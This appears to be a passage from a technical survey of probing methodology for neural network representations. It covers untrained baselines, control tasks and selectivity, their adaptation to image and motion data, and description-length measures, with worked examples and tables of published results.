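| NW-UCLA, 10 actions, new camera view | 10.0 | 72.0 | 74.3 | 84.9 |
| UWA3D, 30 actions, third view | 3.3 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| UWA3D, 30 actions, fourth view | 3.3 | 51.5 | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| NTU, 60 actions, new camera view | 1.7 | 56.4 | 48.1 | 76.3 |
| NTU, 60 actions, new people | 1.7 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 50.7 |

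The untrained encoder's improvement over guessing was 73 to 83 percent as large as the best trained version's. On NTU with a new camera view, it beat the trained LongT GAN by 8 points. On UWA3D, it beat some networks trained with action labels, including one that scored 36.4 and 26.2 percent on the two views. Su and colleagues say many supervised networks do badly on UWA3D partly because it is small, with ten people performing each action four times.

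Much of this accuracy may come from preprocessing. Su and colleagues moved every skeleton so that its root joint started at the origin and rotated it to a standard orientation, which removes much of the difference between camera views. Random layers roughly preserve distances, so sequences that are close after this alignment would tend to stay close in the encoder's features. Applying the nearest-neighbour method directly to the aligned coordinates would show how much the encoder adds.

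A recurrent network's structure also gives some frames more influence than others. This encoder uses gated recurrent units, which compute each new state as a weighted average of the old state and a new candidate value. A gate with a value between 0 and 1 sets how much each contributes. If the network's random weights are small, the gate stays near one half, and a frame's influence halves with every later step, falling to about a thousandth after ten steps. The forward state then describes mainly the last few poses and the backward state the first few. Together they are enough to distinguish sitting down from standing up, even though the two actions contain similar poses in the opposite order. Su and colleagues did not test this calculation, which assumes small weights and sequences without padding. Comparing the encoder with a nearest-neighbour search on the first and last poses would check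 it.

The gap between the trained and untrained encoders in these results reflects more than what the encoder learned. Su and colleagues chose the network's size and other settings by how well it recognised actions with random weights, which favours the baseline. The trained versions, however, benefited from an extra network that compressed the 2,048 features to 256 before the comparison. Training did help, since accuracy started at a substantial level and rose as training went on. But aligned coordinates and a random recurrent network already provided most of the ability to tell these actions apart. Action labels, unlike speed or direction, also do not show which aspect of the movement the features preserved.

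## Control tasks and selectivity for images and motion

An untrained baseline changes only the network's weights, whereas a control task changes only the labels, replacing them with random ones. There is no reason for the network to represent random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang's control task for parts of speech gives each word type one random label. If "dog" gets the label "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences counts as an adverb. Hewitt and Liang drew the labels from the 45 real tags according to their frequencies in the corpus.

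Because the labels follow no rule, a probe cannot infer the label of "dog" from that of "cat". It has to identify each word from the activations and memorise its label. The best possible score is the share of words in the test sentences that also occur in the training data, plus the share that the probe labels correctly by guessing among the rest.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence.

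| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with a network of 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control. The network's 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Unlike the linear probe, the network often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the corpus treats it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name, which the linear probe was less able to do.

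Limiting the probe to 10 hidden units or to rank 10 raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. The rank limit forces the weighted sums through 10 intermediate values. Dropout, which switches off random units during fitting and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. In probes with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

### Images that occur only once

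In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. They leave out that the labels are assigned to word types. This omission matters a great deal for images, because most pictures in a dataset occur only once.

Suppose each picture gets its own random label. Nothing a probe learns from the training pictures then bears on the labels of the test pictures. If label k has probability p_k and the probe gives that answer on a fraction q_k of the test pictures, its expected accuracy is

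p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_K q_K.

With K equally likely labels, this control accuracy is 1/K for every probe, from a linear probe to a billion-parameter network. Selectivity is then accuracy on the real task minus 1/K, which the researcher can compute without running the control.

Accuracy on the training pictures would at least depend on the probe. With 768 features and a constant, a linear probe can fit any two-way labelling of 769 pictures unless their feature vectors all lie in one hyperplane. Hewitt and Liang mention this kind of experiment, where every example gets its own random label, as a way to study how much noise a network can fit. Their own control task instead measures how well the probe can apply the label it memorised for each type to new examples of that type.

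A useful control for images or motion therefore needs types that recur, with different pictures or clips of the same type in the training and test data. A type could be an object photographed from many angles, a scene under different lighting, a prompt from which a generator produces several motions, a trajectory rendered against several backgrounds, or one cell in a planned grid of stimuli.

The type must also be finer than the real label. If a researcher used the eight directions of a rolling ball as types in a control for decoding direction, the random labels would only rename the directions and perhaps merge some. Any probe that had learned direction would also solve the control, so its selectivity would be zero however good the features were.

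Whether a type recurs depends on the split as well as the dataset. Ghorbani generated four motions from each of 250 prompts in every run. A researcher could give each prompt a random label, fit a probe on three of its motions and test it on the fourth, which would measure how well the probe recognises prompts. But Ghorbani tested on held-out prompts, so memorising prompts would not help the probe, and the control would stay at chance and be unnecessary. The control is useful when a researcher splits the motions at random and wants to know how much of the score could come from recognising the prompt.

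### A control for the rolling ball

The main motion dataset of Joseph and colleagues suits a control task well because its 392 clips combine 8 directions, 7 speeds and 7 starting positions. They did not run the control task described here. They use the term "control tasks" for other real tasks, such as counting objects and classifying photographs, which they used to test whether the rise in accuracy a third of the way through the network was specific to motion.

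The real task is to name the ball's direction, with a chance level of 12.5 percent. For the control, each combination of direction and speed is a type, which gives 56 types with 7 clips each. The researcher shuffles 56 labels, seven copies each of the numbers 1 to 8, and assigns one to each type, so all seven clips of a type share a label. A ball that rolls right at the lowest speed might get label 3, and one that rolls right slightly faster might get label 6.

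The researcher then fits the probe on six starting positions (336 clips), tests it on the seventh (56 clips) and repeats this with each position held out in turn. Every cell occurs six times in training and once in the test, so labels memorised in training also apply in the test. The table gives the scores for four ideal cases, averaged over all possible deals and assuming that the probe makes the best use of what it can recognise.

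| What the probe recognises | Direction (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither direction nor speed | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Speed only | 12.5 | 30.5 | −18.0 |
| Direction only | 100 | 32.4 | 67.6 |
| Every combination of the two | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A probe that recognises only direction does better than chance on the control because it can learn the most common label for each direction. On average, that label covers 2.27 of the direction's seven cells, or 32.4 percent. A control score of about 32 percent is far above the chance level of 12.5 percent, but it does not show that the probe has memorised cells. The score typically changes by about 3 points from one deal of the labels to the next, so averaging over ten or more deals is worthwhile.

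In the last row, the features separate all 56 cells, so the probe can attach any label to any cell. The probe still decodes direction perfectly, but the experiment no longer shows that the features represent direction independently of speed.

This can easily happen with a linear probe. The large version of V-JEPA 2 has 1,024 features after averaging, far more than the 56 cells, so a linear probe can usually fit any assignment of labels to the cells' average activations. How well that fit carries over to a new starting position depends on how strongly the activations vary with position. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes also memorised well, scoring 71.2 percent on the control task.

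With only two features, the ball's horizontal and vertical velocity, however, a linear probe can solve the direction task but not the control. It can give each direction weights that point that way and choose the direction with the largest weighted sum, which is correct at every speed. On the control, it can only divide the velocity plane into eight convex regions, which is far too coarse to fit random labels on 56 points. A researcher with 1,024 features can get closer to this case by keeping only the first few principal components, and can plot the scores on both tasks against the number kept.

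Holding out a speed is a more direct test. The researcher fits the probe on six speeds and tests it on the seventh, so none of the training cells appear in the test and memorising them doesn't help. A probe that still predicts the direction correctly must have learned something that holds across speeds. A failure is harder to interpret when the held-out speed is the lowest or highest, because the probe then has to extrapolate.

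### Controls for continuous variables

For a quantity such as speed, the simplest control assigns each type a random value. The researcher shuffles the real speeds among the 56 cells, which preserves their mean and spread. Selectivity is then the probe's R² on the real speeds minus its R² on the shuffled ones. A control probe that fits noise might have an R² of −2, which would add 2 to the selectivity. Counting negative control scores as 0 prevents this.

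Sometimes the type itself is continuous. No two photographs may have an object in exactly the same place, but a researcher can still define a control label as

c(p) = cos(ω·p + b),

where p is the object's position, ω is a random pair of numbers and b is a random shift. Nearby positions then get similar labels, which does the work of a recurring type. A small ω gives one gentle wave across the picture and a large ω gives many narrow stripes. By raising ω until the probe fails, the researcher can find out how fine a pattern of positions the probe can fit.

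For sequences, a common choice is to swap whole trajectories, so that clip 12 receives all of clip 87's labels. The labels then vary as smoothly from frame to frame as the real ones. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, made control labels this way for small sequence models, and control accuracy stayed at the level that position in the sequence alone allows. This is expected whenever whole sequences are held out, since the swapped labels contain nothing to learn except the average at each step.

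A higher score suggests leakage. If frames of the same clip are in both the training and test sets, a probe that copies a neighbouring frame's label will do almost as well on swapped trajectories as on real ones, so its selectivity will be close to 0. To measure memorisation as well, the researcher would have to render each trajectory several times, with different backgrounds or camera angles, and split the versions between the training and test sets.

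Another control task keeps each clip's labels but shifts them in time by a random amount, wrapping those that run off the end back to the beginning. The shift preserves the clip's average, so this control isolates timing. Suppose 60 percent of the variance in speed lies between clips. A probe that only distinguishes fast clips from slow ones has an R² of 0.6 on both the real and the shifted labels, so its selectivity is 0. A probe that reads the speed at every moment has an R² of 1 on the real labels and at most 0.6 on the shifted ones, so its selectivity is at least 0.4.

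The shift should differ between clips. If the labels of every clip shift by five frames, the control becomes a real task, predicting the speed five frames later, which a good representation of motion may well solve. Shifting is also unsuitable for some movements. It doesn't change the labels of a ball rolling at constant speed, and it hardly changes a walker's labels if the shift equals a full stride.

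### Shuffled labels in vision-language models

Studies of vision models often cite Hewitt and Liang for controls that lack a recurring type. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, fitted linear probes to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They probed the image encoder, the projection that converts its output for the language model, and the language model's output. In the spatial task, the probe classified one object as left of, right of, above or below another, so chance was 25 percent.

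For the control, they shuffled the labels and refitted the probes for one model, LLaVA-NEXT. They do not describe any type that links one image's shuffled label to another's.

| Features of LLaVA-NEXT | Real task (%) | Shuffled labels (%) | Selectivity | Real task minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 49.8 | 25.4 | 24.4 | 24.8 |
| Projection | 49.8 | 23.6 | 26.2 | 24.8 |
| Language model's output | 37.6 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 12.6 |

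The last two columns differ by at most 2.5 points, which looks like noise in the control. Chandhok and colleagues take the low control scores as support for their probes. The scores suggest that no information about the test labels leaked into training, but they don't show that the probe was too weak to learn the task by itself, because a far more flexible probe would have passed the same test. One control score also looks wrong. On counting, where the answer was a number from 1 to 4, the probe of the language model's output scored 9.0 percent, although random labels with four equally common values should give about 25 percent.

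The pair of objects in a picture is a natural recurring type for the spatial task. A researcher could label every picture of a dog and a cat "left" and every picture of a dog and a chair "above", whatever the actual arrangement. Linear probes of the same image encoder named objects in this collection with 99.8 percent accuracy, so they might learn many of these labels. The control score could then approach or exceed the 49.8 percent on the real task, which would be a reason to test on unseen pairs of objects.

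Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, ran a similar control on vision-language models that produce a few internal vectors about an image before they answer. They compared five training methods on 191 multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. For each model, they fitted one linear probe to the state from which the model produces its answer and another to the internal vector that it feeds back to itself. Probe accuracy was 48.7 to 69.1 percent on the answer state and 32.5 to 41.9 percent on the internal vector.

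Their control gave each question a random letter. No question occurs in both the training and test sets of a split, so every probe has an expected control accuracy of 25 percent. With 2,048 features and about 153 training questions, the probes could fit almost any set of training letters, but the control could not reveal this.

The reported selectivities are above 25 points for all five models at the first place and below 10 at the second. If the control accuracy were exactly 25 percent, the weakest model would have a selectivity of only 23.7 at the first place, and one model would still have 16.9 at the second. For that model's selectivity to fall below 10, its control accuracy must have been almost 32 percent. With 191 questions, a control score has a standard error of about 3 points, so a single random assignment could produce a score that high, though this is somewhat unlikely. Averaging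 over many assignments would have brought the score close to 25 percent.

The real answers were also unbalanced, with 71 As, 70 Bs, 27 Cs and 23 Ds, whereas the control letters were equally likely. A probe that always answers A is right 37 percent of the time on the real task and 25 percent on the control, so it has a selectivity of 12 points even though it ignores its input. Four of the five probes at the second place did worse than this constant guess. Drawing the control labels with the same frequencies as the real answers, as Hewitt and Liang did, removes the problem.

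### Random labels and shuffled frames in video encoders

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues applied a random-label control to their most flexible probe, a small attention network that reads all the tokens of a video. They tested six models on two benchmarks of possible and impossible events. MVP pairs similar videos with opposite labels, and a pair counts as correct only if the probe labels both videos correctly. Each IntPhys2 scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve in one scene out of six.

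They shuffled the training labels within each pair or scene, refitted the probes and tested them on the true labels. The share of correct pairs fell from 84–95 percent to 9–17 percent, and the share of correct scenes fell from 43–78 percent to 8–20 percent. Accuracy on single MVP videos was 49–51 percent. The pair scores are below the 25 percent expected from independent guesses, probably because the probe often gives two similar videos the same answer, which makes one of them wrong.

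Each pair and scene was confined to the training, validation or test set, so no type appeared in more than one. Punzo and colleagues conclude that their main results depend on the true labels rather than on the capacity of the probe alone. Their control supports the claim about true labels, because it rules out a scoring procedure that rewards any probe, whatever its training labels. It cannot measure capacity, because a probe that had memorised every shuffled training label would also have been at chance on new scenes with true labels. Their split addresses memorisation better, because memorising training pairs does not help a probe on the test set.

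They also ran two controls on the input, keeping the fitted probes and either shuffling the frames of each test video or repeating a single frame for its whole length. On MVP, probes with hidden layers lost 25 to 48 points with shuffled frames and 58 to 87 points with a single repeated frame. For V-JEPA the single-frame score was 0, as it must be when a probe cannot tell the two videos of a pair apart.

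Results on IntPhys2 were more mixed. For V-JEPA 2.1, shuffling the frames did not lower the score of either the linear probe (35 percent of scenes) or the attention probe (61 percent). Punzo and colleagues infer that such scores can come from combining evidence across several frames without using their order. With 51 test scenes, an unchanged score means only that the probe got the same number of scenes right, not necessarily the same scenes, but it is a good reason to doubt that these two probes use the order of events.

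A large loss is harder to interpret because the probes had never been fitted to features of shuffled videos, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information. Refitting the probes on shuffled videos would separate the two causes. These controls test whether a score depends on frame order, but they cannot by themselves show that the score is due to training, because an untrained encoder that combines neighbouring frames might show the same loss.

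### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues object to ranking probes by selectivity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), they treat probing as estimating the mutual information I(T;R), the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T. Any probe gives a lower bound on this amount, and the most accurate probe comes closest to it. On this view, rejecting an accurate probe because it could also learn random labels ignores information that is in the representation.

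In Hewitt and Liang's second task, probes had to find the word on which each word of a sentence depends grammatically. A probe with two hidden layers was 93.9 percent accurate, with a selectivity of 1.9, and a simpler bilinear probe was 89.0 percent accurate, with a selectivity of 6.6. Choosing by selectivity gives up almost 5 points of accuracy, some of which may reflect grammatical information that the bilinear probe cannot extract.

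Pimentel and colleagues propose to keep the real labels and degrade the representation instead. They apply a control function c to it, such as one that replaces the representation of a word in context with a fixed vector for that word. By the data-processing inequality,

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;c(R)),

and the difference measures what context adds. The same inequality limits their approach, however. If total information were the goal, no vision model could ever do better than its pixels, and a random network that loses nothing would equal a trained one. Researchers who probe a layer usually want to know how easy a variable is to extract, and for that they need some measure of the probe's own contribution. According to Ghorbani's summary, Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that ease of extraction still lacks a formal definition.

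Zhu and Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), argue that randomly replacing the labels is equivalent to randomly replacing the representation. They recommend using a control of this kind instead of relying only on the probe's loss on the real task.

A separate objection is that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a language model's own prompting mechanism. The probe learned random tags for words with 74.48 percent accuracy, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had pointed the other way. The paper attributes the conflict to the false assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. A representation that makes words easy to identify helps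 a great deal, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

The same probe can also have several selectivities, one for each control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning will succeed when transplanted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position in the chain. The first control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recovering the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Against the second control, all 50 probes had positive selectivity, with means of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models, so they did more than recognise positions.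 Video researchers could use both controls with time step in place of chain position.

This dependence on the control is a problem for anyone who treats selectivity as a property of the probe. It is less serious if the study names the type and reports both scores, because the control score then measures how well this probe can use this representation to recognise that type. Hewitt and Liang presented selectivity as context for accuracy, and accepted that researchers might prefer a more flexible probe for a task such as grammatical dependence. A sensible use of selectivity is to choose between probes with nearly equal scores on the real task, as in the first and third rows of their results above. Voita and Titov argue that description length makes tuning the probe this way unnecessary.

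### High selectivity without training

Both terms of selectivity come from the same network with the same weights, so an untrained network can have high selectivity. Hewitt and Liang measured a similar case by feeding ELMo's trained word vectors, which ignore context, into a recurrent network with random weights and comparing its output with ELMo's two trained layers. The control scores in the table are calculated from the other two columns.

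| Features, linear probe | Part of speech (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recurrent network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The weights that combine the words in the random network are untrained, yet its selectivity of 20.6 is 79 percent of the selectivity of ELMo's first layer. Someone who saw only this number might wrongly conclude that the network had learned parts of speech in context.

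A probe on the second trained layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the random network, but 10.8 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relies less on word identity in the trained layer and must use something that training produced. That is plausible, but nearly all of the difference in selectivity comes from lower accuracy on the control task. The scores directly show that words are harder to identify from the trained layer, while parts of speech are about as easy to read.

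With motion data, a probe may reach perfect accuracy and high selectivity even when no part of the network has been trained. Suppose a tracking system records a marker that moves across a plane with the ball's 56 velocities, and a random linear layer with four units receives the marker's coordinates in two successive frames. A linear probe can almost surely recover the velocity exactly and classify all eight directions without error. For any given starting position, however, it can divide the velocities into only eight convex regions, so it fails on most random assignments of labels. The control shows that the probe did not memorise the cells, but the direction was already in the coordinates.

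Replacing the four units with thousands of random ReLU units allows a linear probe to separate all 56 velocities. The control score then rises and selectivity falls, again without any training. The selectivities of two networks are therefore comparable only when their probes receive the same number of features and have equally well-tuned penalties.

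## Measuring probe effort by description length

Accuracy is measured after a probe has trained on all its labels, and it doesn't show how many labels the probe needed or how complex it had to be. Two networks can therefore have the same probe accuracy even if a probe learns a variable from 50 clips with one network and needs 500 with the other. Selectivity compares two accuracies, so it can miss this difference too.

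Zhang and Bowman revealed such differences by using fewer training labels, and Hewitt and Liang by using smaller probes. Voita and Titov replace both adjustments with a single measure, description length in bits.

### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a network's activations for a set of clips, but only the sender knows which way the ball rolls in each. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. The whole dataset then costs

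L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

bits, where hᵢ is the list of activations for clip i and yᵢ is its label. This is the cross-entropy loss that researchers already minimise when they fit a classifier. With eight equally likely directions and no probe, each label costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A probe that gives the correct direction a probability of 0.5 reduces the cost to 1 bit, and a probability of 0.93 reduces it to 0.1 bits. A probability of 0.01 raises it to 6.6 bits.

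Code length therefore penalises overconfidence, which accuracy does not measure. Suppose two probes are both right on 90 percent of clips. One gives its chosen direction a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other seven, so it needs an average of 0.75 bits per label. The other gives its choice a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest in the same way. It needs an average of 1.28 bits, because each label it gets wrong takes almost 13 bits to encode.

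The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the fitted probe, which the receiver does not have. A linear probe with 768 features and eight classes has 6,152 parameters. At 32 bits each, they would take 196,864 bits to send, 64 times as many as sending 1,024 labels without a probe. Voita and Titov used two codes that account for the probe in fewer bits.

### Paying for the weights directly

The variational code sends each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Fitting the probe produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that matter and wide for weights that don't. The code length is

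L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_w(yᵢ | hᵢ)],

where the expectation is over weights w drawn from β. The second part is the expected cost of the labels. KL(β ‖ α), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the cost of the probe and grows as β moves away from the prior.

If a weight has a standard normal prior and the labels carry no information about it, β equals the prior and the weight adds no bits to the description length. A weight with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 under β adds 0.64 bits. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.1 bits. A probe that needs many precise weights therefore takes many bits to describe, even if it predicts well.

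Voita and Titov chose a prior that also removes units the probe does not need. They started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and fitted the probe to ELMo's word vectors. In the two layers, 33 and 49 units remained for real parts of speech, compared with 214 and 137 for the random labels of Hewitt and Liang's control task.

### Learning from one block to the next

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. The sender and receiver agree on a kind of probe, a fitting procedure and a random seed, then divide the labels into blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the second block. They refit the probe to both blocks, use it for the third, and so on until the receiver has everything:

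L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ log₂ p_s(labels of block s + 1 | their activations),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and p_s is the probe fitted to blocks 1 to s. A probe that learns from few examples makes the later blocks cheap.

In an invented example, a researcher has 1,024 clips of balls rolling in eight directions and divides them into blocks of 32, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. The researcher encodes the directions once using a trained network's activations and once using those of an untrained copy.

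| Clips in the block | Clips already sent | Trained, bits per label | Trained, bits for the block | Untrained, bits per label | Untrained, bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 3.0 | 96.0 | 3.0 | 96.0 |
| 32 | 32 | 1.0 | 32.0 | 2.5 | 80.0 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.6 | 38.4 | 2.0 | 128.0 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.3 | 38.4 | 1.4 | 179.2 |
| 256 | 256 | 0.15 | 38.4 | 0.7 | 179.2 |
| 512 | 512 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 0.1 | 51.2 |
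| **Total** | | | **294.4** | | **713.6** |

The untrained network's labels took 419.2 more bits to encode in total, because its probe learned more slowly. A single test after 512 training clips would not show this difference, since both probes would then need 0.1 bits per label. Both totals are far below the 3,072 bits needed without a probe, so the architecture and the input still account for much of the reduction.

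The online code can also give a rough estimate of the bits needed to describe the probe. If the final probe could encode all 1,024 labels at 0.1 bits each, they would take 102.4 bits. Subtracting this from each total code length leaves 192.0 bits for the trained network and 611.2 for the untrained one. Voita and Titov interpret this remainder as the probe's share of the code length, and found that it followed the same trends as the divergence term in the variational code.

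### Trained, untrained and random labels in text

In their control-task experiment, Voita and Titov measured code length in kilobits (kbit). They used a probe with two hidden layers, which Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity.

| ELMo features | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kbit) | Online code, random tags (kbit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
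| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because only the real tags depend on context, which these vectors lack. The random tags still took 75 percent more bits to encode, because the probe had to learn each word's tag separately.

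Code length also gave more stable rankings than accuracy. Voita and Titov repeated the word-vector test with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Accuracy ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of the ten cases, but the real tags always had the shorter code. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

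For an untrained baseline, they kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices. The table gives results for the first layer above the word vectors on four of their seven tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, trained (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Online code, trained (kbit) | Online code, random (kbit) | Online code, word vectors alone (kbit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
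| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 60 |

Voita and Titov present the gap in code length between trained and untrained networks as a clearer sign of training than the gap in accuracy. The code-length gap looks clearer partly because the two are measured on different scales. On parts of speech, the gaps were 102 kbit and 2.1 points of accuracy, but the untrained network's error rate was almost double the trained network's, at 4.3 percent against 2.2, while its code was 53 percent longer. On phrase types, code length separated the networks more strongly, with the untrained network's code 90 percent longer and its error rate 65 percent higher.

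The random layers also produced much of the trained layer's saving on some tasks. On parts of speech, they saved 168 kbit compared with the word vectors alone, which is 62 percent of the 270 kbit that the trained layer saved. On phrase types, they saved only 12 percent as much as the trained layer.

The two codes usually agreed, but they disagreed when the probe used ELMo's second layer to judge whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kbit, against 65 for the random one). The variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kbit against 56.8), although the random network's probe was less accurate. A researcher who computed only the variational code would have drawn the opposite conclusion about training.

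### Compressing the labels of images

The online code had already worked well on images. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how well whole networks compress image labels. They trained every weight instead of fitting a probe to a frozen network, so their results describe learning from pixels. The labels for MNIST's 60,000 training digits take 199 kbit to encode without a model.

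| Code | MNIST (kbit) | CIFAR-10 (kbit) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Variational | 22 to 24 | 89.0 |
| Online | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Online, switching between networks | 4.05 | 34.6 |

The variational code was at least five times longer than the online code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10, even though its fitting procedure minimises code length directly. Blier and Ollivier did not determine why, but the approximate distribution over weights may have been too crude, or the optimisation may have failed to find the best one. Voita and Titov suspect that the difference between these results and their own comes from the particular variational method used.

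A large network can reach high training accuracy by memorising a random label for every training image, but no code is likely to compress such labels by more than a few bits. Blier and Ollivier prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ), n random labels from K classes take at least n log₂ K − δ − 1 bits under any code. For 1,024 clips with eight random directions, the chance that a code saves more than 11 bits out of 3,072 is below one in a thousand.

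In control tasks where no image recurs, every probe has the same expected accuracy. The online code can still show some of a probe's flexibility, because a probe that memorises random labels and becomes overconfident needs more than log₂ K bits per label on the next block. When words recur, a probe can reuse each word's random tag, which is why Voita and Titov's random tags compressed almost tenfold with ELMo's first layer.

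### Switching between probes of different sizes

A flexible probe often predicts badly at first and well later, and its early losses count toward the total description length. Blier and Ollivier saw this with their best CIFAR-10 network. After 1,000 images it was encoding new labels in fewer bits than would be needed without a model, but it took 5,000 images to offset its early losses. They avoided these losses by switching from a simple model to a complex one as data accumulated, which reduced the total from 45.3 kbit to 34.6 kbit.

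*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) uses this idea to compare frozen vision encoders. Several probes, from a linear one to networks with seven hidden layers, learn from the same sequence of labels. Before each label, the method mixes their predictions, giving more weight to probes that have predicted well so far. It also allows for the best probe to change, with a probability proportional to 1/t at label t. With eight probes, 1,024 labels and a single change, switching adds at most 16 bits to the description length, according to the bound the paper uses.

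They compared six encoders pretrained on ImageNet, using the 19 datasets of the VTAB benchmark, which cover natural photographs, specialised images such as satellite and medical pictures, and "structured" tasks such as judging an object's location, orientation or distance. The encoders were three ResNet-50s and three vision transformers (ViT-B/16), with different training objectives. The table gives each encoder's average rank, where 1 is best.

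| Encoder and training | Linear probe accuracy | Best accuracy of deeper probes | Code length with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, DINO | 2.26 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| ResNet, BYOL | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.53 |
| ViT, MAE | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.79 |
| ViT, with labels | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.16 |
| ResNet, SimCLR | 4.53 | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| ResNet, with labels | 3.82 | 4.45 | 4.42 |

The supervised ResNet ranks third with a linear probe but last by code length. However, two average ranks had to differ by at least 1.894 to be significantly different, and the average ranks of the four lowest encoders are within 0.63 of one another. Li and colleagues also conclude that BYOL beats SimCLR with the same architecture, although that gap is only 1.68, which is below the threshold too.

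Their analysis of which probe the method selected is more informative for motion research. For DINO's features, the method most often selected a linear probe or one hidden layer on the natural photographs. On the structured tasks it selected at least three hidden layers, including three for the location of a simple shape and seven for the camera's elevation in images of toys. Spatial variables can thus be present in a pretrained encoder but take more effort to extract than object categories. All six encoders were trained, so these results cannot show how much training reduced that effort.

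*Pareto Probing* (2020) measures accuracy and complexity separately instead of adding them up in bits. It plots the accuracy of many probes against their complexity and keeps those that no other probe beats on both. These probes form a frontier, and the area under it gives a single score.

Suppose a researcher limits a linear probe for eight directions to ranks 1 to 7, where the rank is the number of intermediate values it may use. On a trained network that represents direction as a point on a circle, accuracy might be 35 percent at rank 1 and 95 percent from rank 2 onwards. On an untrained network, it might rise through 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 and 90 to 95 percent. Both reach the same final accuracy, but the average over the seven ranks is 86 percent for the trained network and 62 percent for the untrained one. The area under the accuracy curve is defined only if complexity has an upper limit,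 and the choice of limit affects the score. The number of classes sets a natural limit for linear probes, but the researcher has to choose one for probes with hidden layers.

### Rankings that change with the size of the dataset

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) criticise description length for depending on how many labels the researcher happens to have. They plot a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples. Final loss is the height of the curve at one point, and the online code length is the area under it up to that point. If the curves of two networks cross, either measure can favour one network on a small dataset and the other on a large one.

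Which of two representations is better can depend on the number of examples. In one puzzle, each example is a string of d bits, and its label says whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation gives the label, but wrongly in a fixed share of cases, and the other gives the raw string. With few examples, the noisy label is far better because there is too little data to work out the secret positions. Once a researcher has d linearly independent strings with their labels, simple algebra recovers the positions exactly, and the raw string allows perfect prediction.

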